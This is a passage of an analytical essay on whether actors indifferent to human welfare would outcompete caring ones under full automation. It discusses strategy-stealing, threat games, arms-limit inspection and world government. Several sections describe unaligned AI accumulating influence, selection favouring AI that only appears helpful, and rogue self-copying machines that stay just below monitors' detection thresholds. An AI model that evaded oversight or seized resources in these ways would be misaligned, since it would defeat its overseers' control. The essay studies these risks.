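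Advanced industry has also benefited from open inquiry. Nazi Germany drove out Jewish physicists, and several of them later helped to build the American atomic bomb. In 1948 Soviet officials suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories, and this held back Soviet biology for years. These are selected examples too, and China's success in electric vehicles and drones is evidence against a simple rule that advanced industry needs open inquiry. If AI systems did the research, a ruler could do without independent-minded scientists, but he would still need to hear unwelcome results.

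Trade restrains ruthless rulers less than it first appears to, because it seems to reward being reliable towards foreigners more than treating people well at home. A country that buys chip-making machines from abroad has a good reason to keep its promises to the seller, but foreigners also trade readily with Gulf monarchies that jail their critics.

### How competition selects among societies

Dafoe explains how a local advantage might become a general tendency. In his view, a new technology only creates an option, and military and economic competition forces societies to take it. A society can choose its own tools and customs for a while, but it needs resources to sustain them, and eventually it has to deal with a stronger neighbour. He places this competition below the natural environment, which can ruin a society that has beaten all its rivals.

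His main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and, by his account, paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. Historians dispute how much of the skill Japan lost. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and demonstrated its cannon. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Because the sea protected Japan, it had been able to choose for two centuries to do without guns, a choice that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had.

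When competition pushed Japan towards modern industry, its new government introduced compulsory schooling as well as conscription, so the effect was not simply to make rule more ruthless. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, similarly argues that sovereign states beat other forms of government partly by making their economies more rational, for example by standardising weights and measures, which increased their capacity for war. Competition favours whatever works, and that included schools when armies and factories needed literate people. Under full automation, the same pressure could lead states to neglect schools, even if competition became no fiercer.

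There is fairly good evidence that competition drives the adoption of technology. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two centuries of data and finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. This also suggests that a state far ahead of its rivals would face less competitive pressure, leaving it equally free to treat people better or worse.

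Competition may explain less about how rulers treat their own people. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the well-known theory that foreign threats make rulers extract more from their populations. In its model, leaders take as much as they can whether or not they face a threat, and outside competition speeds up centralisation only where rulers already prefer to govern directly. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, although he thinks warnings about falling behind a rival can still drive reform.

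### Before full automation

Surveillance and expensive weapons already strengthen rulers, even without AI that can do every job. Rulers' dependence on workers has hardly begun to fall. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received around 60% of American output for over a century. Soldiers could lose their importance well before workers do, because a ruler who wants to be safe from a coup has to automate only enough force to hold the capital. The order matters because workers and soldiers restrain him in different ways.

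| | The ruler needs human soldiers | The ruler has robot soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| **The ruler needs workers** | Strikes and mutinies can both restrain him | He can crush protests, but killing or starving workers costs him output |
| **Machines do the work** | He can ignore strikes, but soldiers may side with their families | Neither strikes nor mutinies restrain him |

Oil states come closest to the lower left case, and no state has ever been in the lower right one. A country could reach the upper right case with far less automation than the growth argument requires. That would be dangerous for ordinary people, but its rulers would still have a selfish reason to keep them alive and able to work.

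### Lost bargaining power and mistreatment

Rulers who don't need their people won't necessarily mistreat them, though people who make this argument often assume they will. Qatar's treatment of its citizens is a counterexample. Rulers can have other reasons to treat people well, including affection, religion, national pride and habit, and full automation would make it much cheaper to do so.

A simple rule shows how these reasons combine. Let c be the cost of giving everyone a decent life, w the value to the ruler of people's work and taxes, r the loss from revolts that decent treatment prevents, and v what the ruler would give up purely for people's sake, all as shares of output. He provides for people if:

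w + r + v > c

Suppose a decent life for everyone costs 30% of output, and the ruler would give up 3% of output purely for people's sake. While their work is worth 40% of output to him, he provides for them. If automation makes their work worthless and robot police remove the threat of revolt, he stops, because 3% is less than 30%. But if the cost of a decent life stays fixed while output grows, it falls below 3% of output after four doublings, and he provides for them again. Under a mildly benevolent ruler, the danger would be greatest in the first few years after people stopped being useful to him, when supporting them still took a large share of output.

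The rule leaves out anything the ruler might gain by harming people. A completely indifferent ruler, with v at zero, would never provide for people he didn't need, though he might leave them alone. A ruler who wanted their land, feared them or enjoyed dominating them might treat them much worse, and this would be easier if enforcement took few resources.

Losing bargaining power would be a serious danger even if most rulers were decent, because people would have no way to remove one who wasn't. If each new ruler had a 90% chance of being decent, the chance of ten decent rulers in a row would be about 35%.

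## Checking whether actors who care about people can copy the winning strategy

An actor who cares about people could gain power in the same ways as its indifferent rivals, then spend what it gains on people. If the winning strategy is to reinvest everything or buy up mines, it can do that too. Shulman's argument about settling the stars relied on such imitation, and others have tried to work out when it succeeds.

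### The argument from symmetry

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with alien goals control the other 1%. He asks whether about 99% of the universe's resources would eventually serve human purposes. Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, had given a reason to think so in a mathematical post, *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*.

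Taylor's proof is about a game in which players compete for shares of a fixed prize. The game is unit-sum, meaning the shares always add up to one, and symmetric, meaning a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is. Suppose 99 humans play against one AI. The humans learn the AI's policy, which may involve chance, and each follows it independently. All 100 players are then following the same policy, so each expects 1% of the prize and the humans together expect 99%. If the AI controlled five of the 100 players, the 95 humans would split into 19 groups of five, and each group would copy the AI's five. The humans don't need to know which moves are good, because a bad policy hurts the AI as much as it hurts them.

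The guarantee is weaker for small majorities. Taylor's method guarantees only half of the prize to any coalition with between half and two-thirds of the players, and a commenter on her post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible. Suppose five people each put down a dollar and choose red or blue, and everyone who picks the more popular colour loses their dollar to those who picked the other. Two allies who choose different colours will get at least half of the five dollars whatever the other three do, so the other three can't guarantee themselves more than half, even though they are 60% of the players. A group of caring states with 60% of world output therefore couldn't use this argument to claim 60% of the future.

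### Copying moves and having an equally good strategy

Real contests are not symmetric, because actors start in different circumstances. A landlocked state can't copy its rival's port, and nobody can buy a mine that someone else has already bought. Taylor therefore suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's own circumstances into resources. The landlocked state would then copy its rival's strategy by building a railway instead of a port. She admits that it isn't obvious how to interpret a rival's behaviour in this way, or how to learn enough about it to copy it.

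Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption avoids some of this difficulty. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it. If the humans have an equally good option and AI systems able to find it, they don't have to watch the unaligned AI and copy its moves.

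The assumption that caring actors can copy the winning strategy is most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI, meaning one that does what its owners want, can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. The success of other strategies depends on the size of the group using them. Preferring to deal with partners who share one's values works better for a 99% majority than for a 1% minority, so a majority can copy a minority that does this, but not the other way round. Caring actors would therefore have much less reason for confidence if they were the minority.

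Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to reason from, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build powerful AI without learning to make it do what they want. Building such an AI would help only whoever shared its goals. The AI itself would gain an advantage, but an indifferent dictator would be no better off than an elected government, since neither could control the AI.

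### One-time losses and lasting ones

Humans want many things besides influence over the distant future. Christiano supposes that the AI spends all its resources on gaining influence while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI then ends up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He argues that the human share falls only once, because the tenth that humans devote to the long run can grow as fast as the AI's resources. The majority might also recover some of the loss by taxing savers.

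This reply works only if humans divide their wealth once, rather than consuming a large share of their output every year. In the table, the AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and doubles them annually. The second column shows its share of the resources being used to gain influence, and the third shows its share of all resources.

| Years | Humans set aside nine-tenths of their wealth at the start | Humans reinvest half of their output every year | Chance that humans have been eliminated, at 5% a year |
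|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 9% | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 9% | 24% | 40% |
| 20 | 9% | 91% | 64% |

If the humans spend half of their output, the AI overtakes them in about 13 years, even though this looks like a smaller sacrifice than giving up nine-tenths of their wealth. A fixed bill for food and housing has a similar effect to the one-time loss. If it took four-fifths of the humans' initial output, the AI's long-run share would rise from 1% to only about 5%. This result depends heavily on the starting shares. If caring and indifferent actors began with equal shares, the same bill would leave the caring ones with a sixth of the total.

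Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, called the reply about a one-time advantage "too glib" in the comments on Christiano's essay. He argued that if people would decide on reflection that the long run deserves much more weight than they give it now, a single loss could deprive them of much of what they would have valued most. Christiano answered that he shared the worry that people neglect the long run, and was particularly concerned that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

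Dai also saw a conflict between keeping AI obedient and making it competitive. An AI that follows its owner's wishes will also follow the owner's mistakes, which an unaligned rival can exploit. Christiano replied that the owner's wish could be as broad as gaining influence and keeping it under the owner's control, rather than a narrower instruction such as starting a car company. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, and suspected him of using narrow wishes to argue for safety and broad ones to argue for competitiveness. Christiano said that the AI he had in mind would follow what people would want after thinking it over. They did not settle the disagreement. If Dai is right, the mistakes would recur, so owners who care about people would lose a little growth every year rather than suffer a single loss.

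### Food, safe surroundings and persuasion

Keeping people alive means protecting the air, water and farmland they depend on. Christiano notes that an AI interested only in paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin ecosystems, since it needs neither people nor nature. But machines depend on power stations and chip factories, so it isn't clear which side would have more to protect.

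Shelters and air filters for a stable population are a fixed cost. But if attackers could use their own growth to build ever more dangerous weapons, the cost of defence would grow as fast as output. Caring actors would then grow more slowly for as long as the contest lasted, and they could be eliminated if their defences failed. Christiano considers the extreme precaution of putting people into storage and reviving them when it's safe. He thinks this would work but that most people would hate a world that needed it, and he doesn't expect it to be necessary.

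An attacker could also change what people want instead of killing them. If an AI serves whatever its owner wants, anyone who can manipulate the owner can redirect the AI. The owner could avoid this by talking to almost nobody, but few people would accept such a life. An idea like Christiano's example, "maximize the complexity of the universe", might also win converts more easily than a subtle set of human values. If 2% of a caring actor's supporters defected with their wealth every year, the effect would be the same as a lower growth rate. In a dictatorship, persuading one person might be enough to end the state's concern for welfare.

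### Scruples and time to reflect

An actor who cares about people may refuse to use some winning methods. Christiano admits that strong preferences about how to acquire resources probably break his assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects most such preferences to be compatible with gathering and defending resources, though he isn't confident.

How far an actor falls behind depends on what it refuses to do. A government that won't evict farmers from a twentieth of its land loses the use of that land, but its rivals gain no further advantage until land runs short. A government that consults residents before every project is delayed each time it builds. In Binder's estimates, ordinary construction delays leave an automated economy a third as large after ten years as it would be without them. Rules that slowed growth by the same amount again would shrink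 the economy by the same factor again. So a government that cares about people might do better to keep a few absolute prohibitions and drop most of the rules that slow every project.

Some scruples also help an actor compete. An actor known to lie, for example, will find it harder to borrow or make treaties. But Carlsmith doubts that the success of liberal democracies over the past century shows that decent methods win in general. Few of the possible political systems were tried in that time, and some untried ones might be both crueller and more competitive.

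Flexible influence lets people gather resources now and decide later what to use them for, so reflection puts them at a disadvantage only when it delays the gathering. If output doubles annually, an actor that spends a year deciding whether its AI is safe to use ends up half the size it would have been, and its size relative to its rivals stays half what it would have been. That is a one-time loss unless something irreversible happens during the year. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried about this happening in space, where a race to launch probes would favour whoever thought least before launching. Carlsmith adds that less cautious actors might win even when they are making mistakes by their own standards.

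### Threats and recklessness

Christiano describes a world in which 1% of the agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The other 99% can't copy this strategy, because carrying out the threat would destroy what they care about, and everyone knows it. He has no firm view on how serious the problem is. He worries less about agents who take risks because they don't care whether the world survives, since he thinks causing extinction on purpose is much easier than causing it by accident.

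Dai's later *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a game in which a player indifferent to disaster wins without anyone having to carry out a threat. Both players are consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, so scruples play no part. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and ruin for both at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

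If A passes, B will press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than a 50% chance. Passing is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing the button is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, to A, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders and B wins without risk. B has the advantage because it doesn't mind whether A wins or both are ruined. A can't copy that attitude without ceasing to care about the world B would leave behind.

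The result depends on how bad B's victory would be. If A valued it at 1 instead of 2, surrender would be worth less than pressing the button, so A would press it and accept a 40% chance of ruin. A caring state might therefore give way to a selfish but tolerable rival and fight a monstrous one. Fighting would reduce its disadvantage but put everybody in more danger.

A commenter replied to Dai that if people had fully solved the problem of controlling AI, the contest over long-run resources would be close to unit-sum, meaning that one actor's gain would be another's loss. The commenter allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical catastrophe that would destroy everything and that a tiny group might be able to trigger. Dai answered that the possibility of a destructive war is enough to make the assumption false. Dai seems right about states, whose nuclear weapons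 already let them ruin each other. A caring state that gave in to a threat once would suffer a one-time loss, but if the threat worked every year, the repeated losses would slow the state's growth.

### Values that prize expansion for its own sake

Nearly all the difficulties so far arise because caring actors have to protect some things or refuse to do others. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether good values could lose even if everyone could align AI perfectly. His example is parents who hire a guard for their children. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith is sure that human labour eventually won't be able to compete with machines, but human values could still direct the machines, as the parents direct the guard.

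Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two ways in which competition might go wrong. One is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so would gain from an agreement. In the other, some values give their holders an advantage in the contest, which they would have no reason to give up. His main example is the locust, which wants only to expand.

Dai offers a small model that helps to show the difference. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They burn some of what they own to send out ships, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what each has burned. A player that burns c while its rival burns d ends up with:

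(0.5 − c) + c/(c + d)

In equilibrium, each player burns 0.25 of a galaxy, and they split the new galaxy evenly. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, although each could have had nearly a whole one if they had agreed to burn very little. Neither player gains on the other.

If one of the players is a locust that sees no value in keeping its old territory, it burns its entire 0.5. The other player does best to burn about 0.21, so the locust takes 71% of the second galaxy. If they compete in the same way for a third and a fourth galaxy, the locust takes 84% and then 92%. The other player could match it by burning everything, but would then have nothing left of what it wanted to keep. It still holds about 0.6 of a galaxy in the end, provided that it can defend it. (It looks only one galaxy ahead in this calculation. If it planned further ahead it would burn more and lose less ground.)

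Burning more may not help as much as the model assumes. Some commenters who replied to Dai thought probes could travel at nearly the speed of light using a small fraction of the available energy. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times as much energy and shortens the journey by less than 1%. Dai answered that a player could send more ships instead of faster ones. On Earth, a locust-like state might ruin its climate and farmland to grow slightly faster, and a caring state couldn't copy that without harming its people. The caring state would grow more slowly as long as there were resources left to burn, but it would risk elimination only if the faster-growing state could also conquer it.

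The origin of locusts is less clear. When an audience member said that the asymmetries could favour either side, Carlsmith conceded that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could choose the most dangerous rival from all possible values. A bad actor might also have scruples, or fragile creatures of its own to protect. Competitiveness also depends on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Carlsmith still concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. He expects something like locusts because anyone who starts to value useful things, such as growth or power, for their own sake may gain a small advantage, and competition could then push values steadily in that direction.

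If locusts won, the world might still have some value. They would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships, and Carlsmith thinks it an open question whether any sufficiently intelligent mind would be conscious. He is more doubtful that they would feel pleasure or be kind to the weak.

### Selection among values

Nick Bostrom made an earlier version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which human minds run as software and can copy themselves. In one scenario, these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, which are more efficient, until nobody is conscious any more. In another, minds that spend time on humour, love, art and play lose out to minds that only work and make copies. Bostrom suggested that some of these pleasures may have evolved as hard-to-fake displays of ability, like a peacock's tail. Minds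 that could prove their ability by letting others inspect their code would no longer need such displays. He thought that under some conditions only worldwide coordination could prevent such an outcome.

Bostrom's scenario raises a different problem from feeding a human population. If the workers themselves deserve a good life, the resources needed for their welfare grow with their number, so welfare takes a fixed share of output and lowers the growth rate. A society that let its digital workers rest a tenth of the time would grow about a tenth more slowly than one that gave them no time off. Humans who cared only about other humans would avoid this slowdown, but they would be indifferent to their workers' welfare.

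Small differences in growth take a long time to change who controls an economy. Suppose a harsh group starts with 0.1% of output and grows a tenth faster than everyone else. After everyone else's output has doubled 12 times, which would bring an economy close to the limit set by sunlight on Earth, the group's share is about 0.2%. After another 30 doublings, enough to use all the sun's energy, its share is still less than 2%. Selection among values would matter on this timescale only if the differences in growth were large, or if the group could destroy its rivals.

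The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that his argument isn't compelling as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Dog breeders, for example, choose which dogs reproduce, and they have made dogs tamer than wolves. If people choose which AI systems to copy, selection might favour helpfulness, though it might also favour systems that only appear helpful.

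The debate continued in 2026. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper announced an era of "evolvable AI" and suggested that it might bring a major transition in evolution, of which life has had only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses the same paper more sceptically. The two sides seem to disagree more about whether people will keep control of which systems get copied than about how selection works.

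### Machines that copy themselves in a market

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether market prices could provide that control. In the model, firms own machines that use electricity, which is in fixed supply, to make new machines and consumer goods. Each machine lasts one period, so it must make one copy of itself to keep the number of machines steady. Its software determines how many copies it makes before it turns to consumer goods, and it installs the same software in every copy. People can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

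Suppose a normal machine makes 1.5 units of output, using one unit to replace itself and leaving half a unit for people. A copying error produces a rogue machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.4 units for people. With the same supply of electricity, the rogue type grows by 10% each generation. It would grow a thousandfold in about 73 generations if nothing else changed.

If everyone can see what each machine's software does, prices can stop rogue machines from spreading. Buyers pay nothing for rogue machines, so the owner of one earns only 0.4 from its consumer goods. The electricity to run it costs 0.5, because competition has raised the price until normal machines only break even, so the owner switches it off. But transparency doesn't guarantee this outcome. Ely and Szentes also find prices at which firms are equally willing to run every type of machine, and rogue machines then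 spread even though everyone can identify them.

If nobody can tell the machines apart, rogue ones sell for the same price and get the same electricity, so they spread. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines and people get nothing. The same thing eventually happens even if buyers can measure a machine's behaviour almost perfectly. A machine that makes very few extra copies looks normal nearly all the time, and as the number of extra copies shrinks, the risk of detection falls much faster than the advantage from making them.

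Suppose measurements can be wrong by up to 10%, errors become steadily rarer towards that limit, and buyers scrap the copies of any machine that looks abnormal. A machine that makes 5% too many copies is caught about one time in eight, so its type dies out, but one that makes 1% too many is caught only one time in 200, so its type grows by about 0.5% per generation.

At that speed, the fastest-growing rogue type would take about 1,400 generations to multiply a thousandfold. If measurements were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing type would spread about a hundred times more slowly and need nearly 140,000 generations. A generation might last years for a factory robot but only minutes for software. The theorem shows where the market ends up but not how soon, so better monitoring could be very valuable even though it never removes the problem.

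The result gives some support to Alexander's story about companies that end up trading only with each other, because the slight misalignments in his story are the kind that spread most easily in Ely and Szentes's model.

However, the model depends heavily on machines passing on their own software. If factories loaded every new robot from a checked master copy, an error in one robot would disappear when that robot wore out. Governments could require this, and people would have time to notice that consumer goods were becoming scarce. An indifferent ruler would need the same precaution, because machines that made only machines would produce neither food nor the weapons and palaces he wants.

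## Judging whether agreements could remove the advantage

A state that looked after its people would not have to match a rival's growth if the two had agreed not to race. Binder doubts that such an agreement could last. If the United States gave up robot industry and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both gave it up, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots, and any country that let them in would be much richer within a few years. He writes that this temptation would never fade and that some country would give in to it.

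### Restraint as a game

Suppose two states each choose between restraining their industry and building as fast as they can. The table scores each outcome, with the first state's score before the second's.

| | Second state restrains | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First state builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does better by building, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't build, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore build and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if neither built.

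Inspection can deter a state from building in secret. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability p, early enough for the other state to start building and prevent a lead. The cheater gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3p. Restraint is worth 3, so cheating is worse whenever p is above one in three, and even mediocre inspectors would be good enough. But if building alone led to permanent dominance and was worth 10, p would have to be above 78%. Harsher punishment would lower that threshold to 35% if the other state could reduce a cheater's score to −10, perhaps by cutting off essential supplies. It would also make false accusations more dangerous. Inspectors with a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest state would have a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten years.

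All of this assumes both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, and they may not. Binder thinks everyone could live like a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. The government of a poor country could reasonably refuse to give up that prospect. This is a good reason to look for agreements that limit the race without stopping growth.

Carlsmith sees some hope that better technology would make it easier for rivals in an arms race to keep their promises. But a ruler who wanted expansion for its own sake would prefer a race to mutual restraint, so only the threat of punishment could make him keep an agreement.

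Binder's point about other countries is the strongest part of his argument. If 20 countries could build robot industry and each had a 1% chance of breaking the agreement in any year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did so within ten years. Nuclear weapons have spread less than this sort of arithmetic would suggest, since only nine states have them more than 80 years after the first test. But nuclear weapons don't make their owner rich or produce more weapons, whereas a country with ten robot factories might have twenty a year later.

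Binder's claim that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" seems too strong for the early years, when most countries would still depend on a handful of foreign suppliers. Those suppliers would have to keep an agreement not to sell, but there are far fewer of them than there are governments.

### What an agreement could limit

An agreement removes the advantage of indifference to human welfare only if a state can't use the resources it withholds from its people to get ahead in some other way.

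| What the agreement limits | What an indifferent state could still do with the output it saves |
|---|---|
| Arms | Build factories, and convert them to arms if the agreement fails |
| Industrial growth | Build weapons |
| Arms and industrial growth | Pay for research, luxuries or monuments |
| Claims on resources in space | Outgrow and out-arm its rivals on Earth |
| The share of output that people receive | Nothing extra, if inspectors can check that people receive it |

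Arms limits have the most history. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers fixed the ratio of their battleship fleets and scrapped ships to meet it. They then competed in cruisers, and Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving. An automated economy would make leaving much more dangerous. If two states start with equal industry, and one doubles its industry every year while the other, a caring state, gives half its output to people, the first will have 32 times as much industry after ten years, even if both have kept the same number of weapons. If the agreement then collapsed, the faster grower, once it had converted its factories, could make as many weapons in a month as the caring state could in 32 months.

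A limit on industrial growth addresses the problem more directly. If neither state may double its industrial output more than once every two years, the one that gives half its output to people can still grow as fast as the rules permit, so it does not fall behind. But its rival would have half its output left over and could put all of it into weapons. A growth limit without an arms limit might therefore be worse for the state that supports its people than no agreement, because it would push the rival to arm early.

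A ceiling on the total size of industry would let the caring state catch up with its rival. If the ceiling is ten times the starting size, the rival reaches it in 3.3 years and the caring state in 6.6. The rival's lead peaks at about 3.2 to one and then disappears. On Binder's figures, ten times today's output is nearly enough to give the whole world an American standard of living, so a high ceiling would not have to keep people poor. The difficult period would be the few years when the rival was well ahead and could profit from breaking the agreement.

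Limits on claims in space would address a narrower problem. If states fixed their shares of the solar system's resources in advance, a state that fell a few years behind while supporting its people would not lose its share permanently. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids governments to claim territory in space, but governments disagree about whether companies may own what they mine there. A fixed share is also of little use to a state that can't defend it, so states would still need one of the other limits to contain the leader's advantage.

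States could also agree on how to treat people. One reason governments gave for founding the International Labour Organization in 1919 was that any nation refusing humane working conditions makes it harder for others to improve theirs. That concern is very close to the worry about indifference. The organisation can embarrass governments but has little power to punish them.

The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on whether it required a minimum standard of living per person or a minimum share of output. If two states had equal industries, but one had a billion people and the other ten million, a standard of living that took half of the larger state's output would take only half a percent of the smaller one's. The smaller state would then grow almost as if it had no obligations. A minimum share of output would treat the two states equally, but the smaller one would have to spend much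 of that share on foreigners or make its own citizens extraordinarily wealthy. Rulers would also be tempted to count police and palaces as spending on people.

### How long a hidden industry would take to catch up

Suppose one side freezes its industry and the other secretly starts a new sector 1% as large. The hidden sector has to grow a hundredfold to match the frozen industry, which takes about 6.6 doublings. That takes 6.6 years if the sector doubles every year, but only 20 months if it doubles every three months. The table gives the time left before the sector catches up if inspectors find it later.

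| Size of the hidden sector when inspectors find it | Time until it draws level, doubling every 12 months | Time until it draws level, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 years | 20 months |
| 5% | 4.3 years | 13 months |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 25% | 2 years | 6 months |
| 50% | 1 year | 3 months |

(If the cheater has also kept a declared industry as large as its rival's, it is ahead throughout, and it has twice its rival's total when the hidden sector draws level.)

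The hidden sector could catch up only if the honest side took time to resume growth at the same rate. Some delay is likely, because governments would need to check the evidence, argue about it and restart their factories. Suppose that this takes a year and that inspectors find the sector when it is 10% of the honest side's size. If the sector doubles every year, it will have reached 20% by the time the honest side responds, which is manageable, but if it doubles every three months, it will have reached 160%. Inspectors who could enforce an agreement in the first years of an industrial explosion might therefore be useless once better technology had shortened the doubling time.

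A complete freeze would slow the response to cheating even further. An economy that has stopped growing has little use for machine-tool makers or large construction fleets, but it would need both to start growing again. States that allowed each other slow growth would keep those industries working and could punish a cheater sooner, so a moderate limit is easier to enforce than a total ban.

### Which signs of growth would be hard to hide

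Energy use is probably the best sign of a hidden sector. The United States uses roughly 470 gigawatts of electricity on average. A hidden sector that used 1% of that would need about five large nuclear reactors, or about 400 square kilometres of solar panels. After growing a hundredfold, it would need more reactors than the world runs today, or panels covering nearly the area of Switzerland. Nearly all the energy would end up as heat, which satellites can detect. At first, though, the sector's 1% would be no more than the ordinary year-to-year variation in a large country's electricity use, and a state could disguise a few reactors as a normal power programme.

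Mining makes up only about 1% of output by Binder's count, so it is easy to miss in economic statistics. It is easier to detect in satellite images, which can show open pits growing, since producing a tonne of copper at today's ore grades requires digging up about 200 tonnes of ore. A cheater could avoid opening new pits by buying metal from abroad or from its own declared mines, so inspectors would also have to track the metal.

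The mix of industries would also reveal a fast-growing economy, because such an economy needs far more machinery and construction than today's economies do. A country that claimed not to be growing would need only enough machine tools to replace the ones that wore out. Machine tool sales far above that level would be suspicious even if nobody had found the factories.

Advanced chips are small and easy to smuggle, but few plants can make them, so inspectors could start with the plants. Locating a chip would not show who is using it, though, because customers can rent computing power remotely. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to chips, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new rules extend to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Control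 over supply may also be temporary. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips, which implies that it will eventually be able to do without American ones.

Ordinary-looking factories have hidden large programmes before. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them, much of it disguised as civilian drug and vaccine work. The convention had no inspectors. Insiders, including scientists who defected, revealed much of what outsiders eventually learned. In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's hidden uranium plant at Natanz. Full automation would leave few workers who could talk, which would weaken one of the best ways of catching cheats.

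If industry doubled in size every year, inspectors and satellites together could probably find a hidden sector before it reached a tenth of the size of a rival's industry. Closed dictatorships would still have an advantage, because journalists and opposition politicians make secrets harder to keep in a democracy.

### Coalitions and world government

A coalition could enforce limits without persuading every country to join. If it held more than half of world output, it could also threaten to outgrow anyone who refused, as Davidson's argument about trading blocs implies. A defector that started with 1% of world output would need nearly six doublings to match a coalition with 60%, even if the coalition didn't grow. The members would still have to trust each other, since some of them could later outgrow the rest in the same way.

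The most powerful coalition would be one that controlled the first human-level AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note by MacAskill and Hadshar, considers what happens if progress after that point is so fast that the project that built the AI becomes a world government in practice. The project might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed, stop anyone else from building similar AI and take control of resources in space. Such a government could enforce any limit on industry it chose.

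MacAskill and Hadshar think this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democratic governments. A company's owners represent very few people, and a single government might turn authoritarian with nobody to oppose it. They don't want every country to have a vote, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

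The note recommends fixed votes for each country, so that no country can gain votes by multiplying its population. If each person had a vote and a country could create digital citizens or raise children with robots, the country whose population grew fastest could take over by voting instead of by fighting. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed shares could become very disproportionate as populations changed. They also want the whole arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, as governments did with the satellite organisation Intelsat. They hold all these views weakly and don't claim that such a project would be a good idea overall.

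The hardest problem is making assurances to outsiders credible. Under the proposal, the project would share its benefits with other countries and credibly assure them of their sovereignty, because frightened countries might steal its AI or bomb it before it was finished. But a body strong enough to disarm everyone could also break its promises. Letting outsiders keep nuclear weapons would make the assurances more believable, but then the body couldn't force those countries to accept inspections. The same difficulty applies to the promise to renegotiate.

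An enforcer that prevented every industrial race could itself become ruthless. It would need access to every country to find hidden factories, and enough force to overpower anyone who objected to closing them. No rival would punish it for abusing that power, and if machines did its work, it would not need anyone's labour. But it would also face no competitive pressure to neglect people, so a decent enforcer could be generous, and how people fared would depend on the enforcer's character. Carlsmith treats this as a trade-off, because the controls needed to stop ruthless competition could themselves be oppressive or make bad arrangements permanent.

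Giving inspection and enforcement to separate bodies would reduce the danger to states from a rogue inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but has no army, and the UN Security Council decides on punishment. However, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response, and this arrangement often prevents one. An agreement that had to stop a hidden sector within ten months would fail if vetoes often blocked action.

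### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

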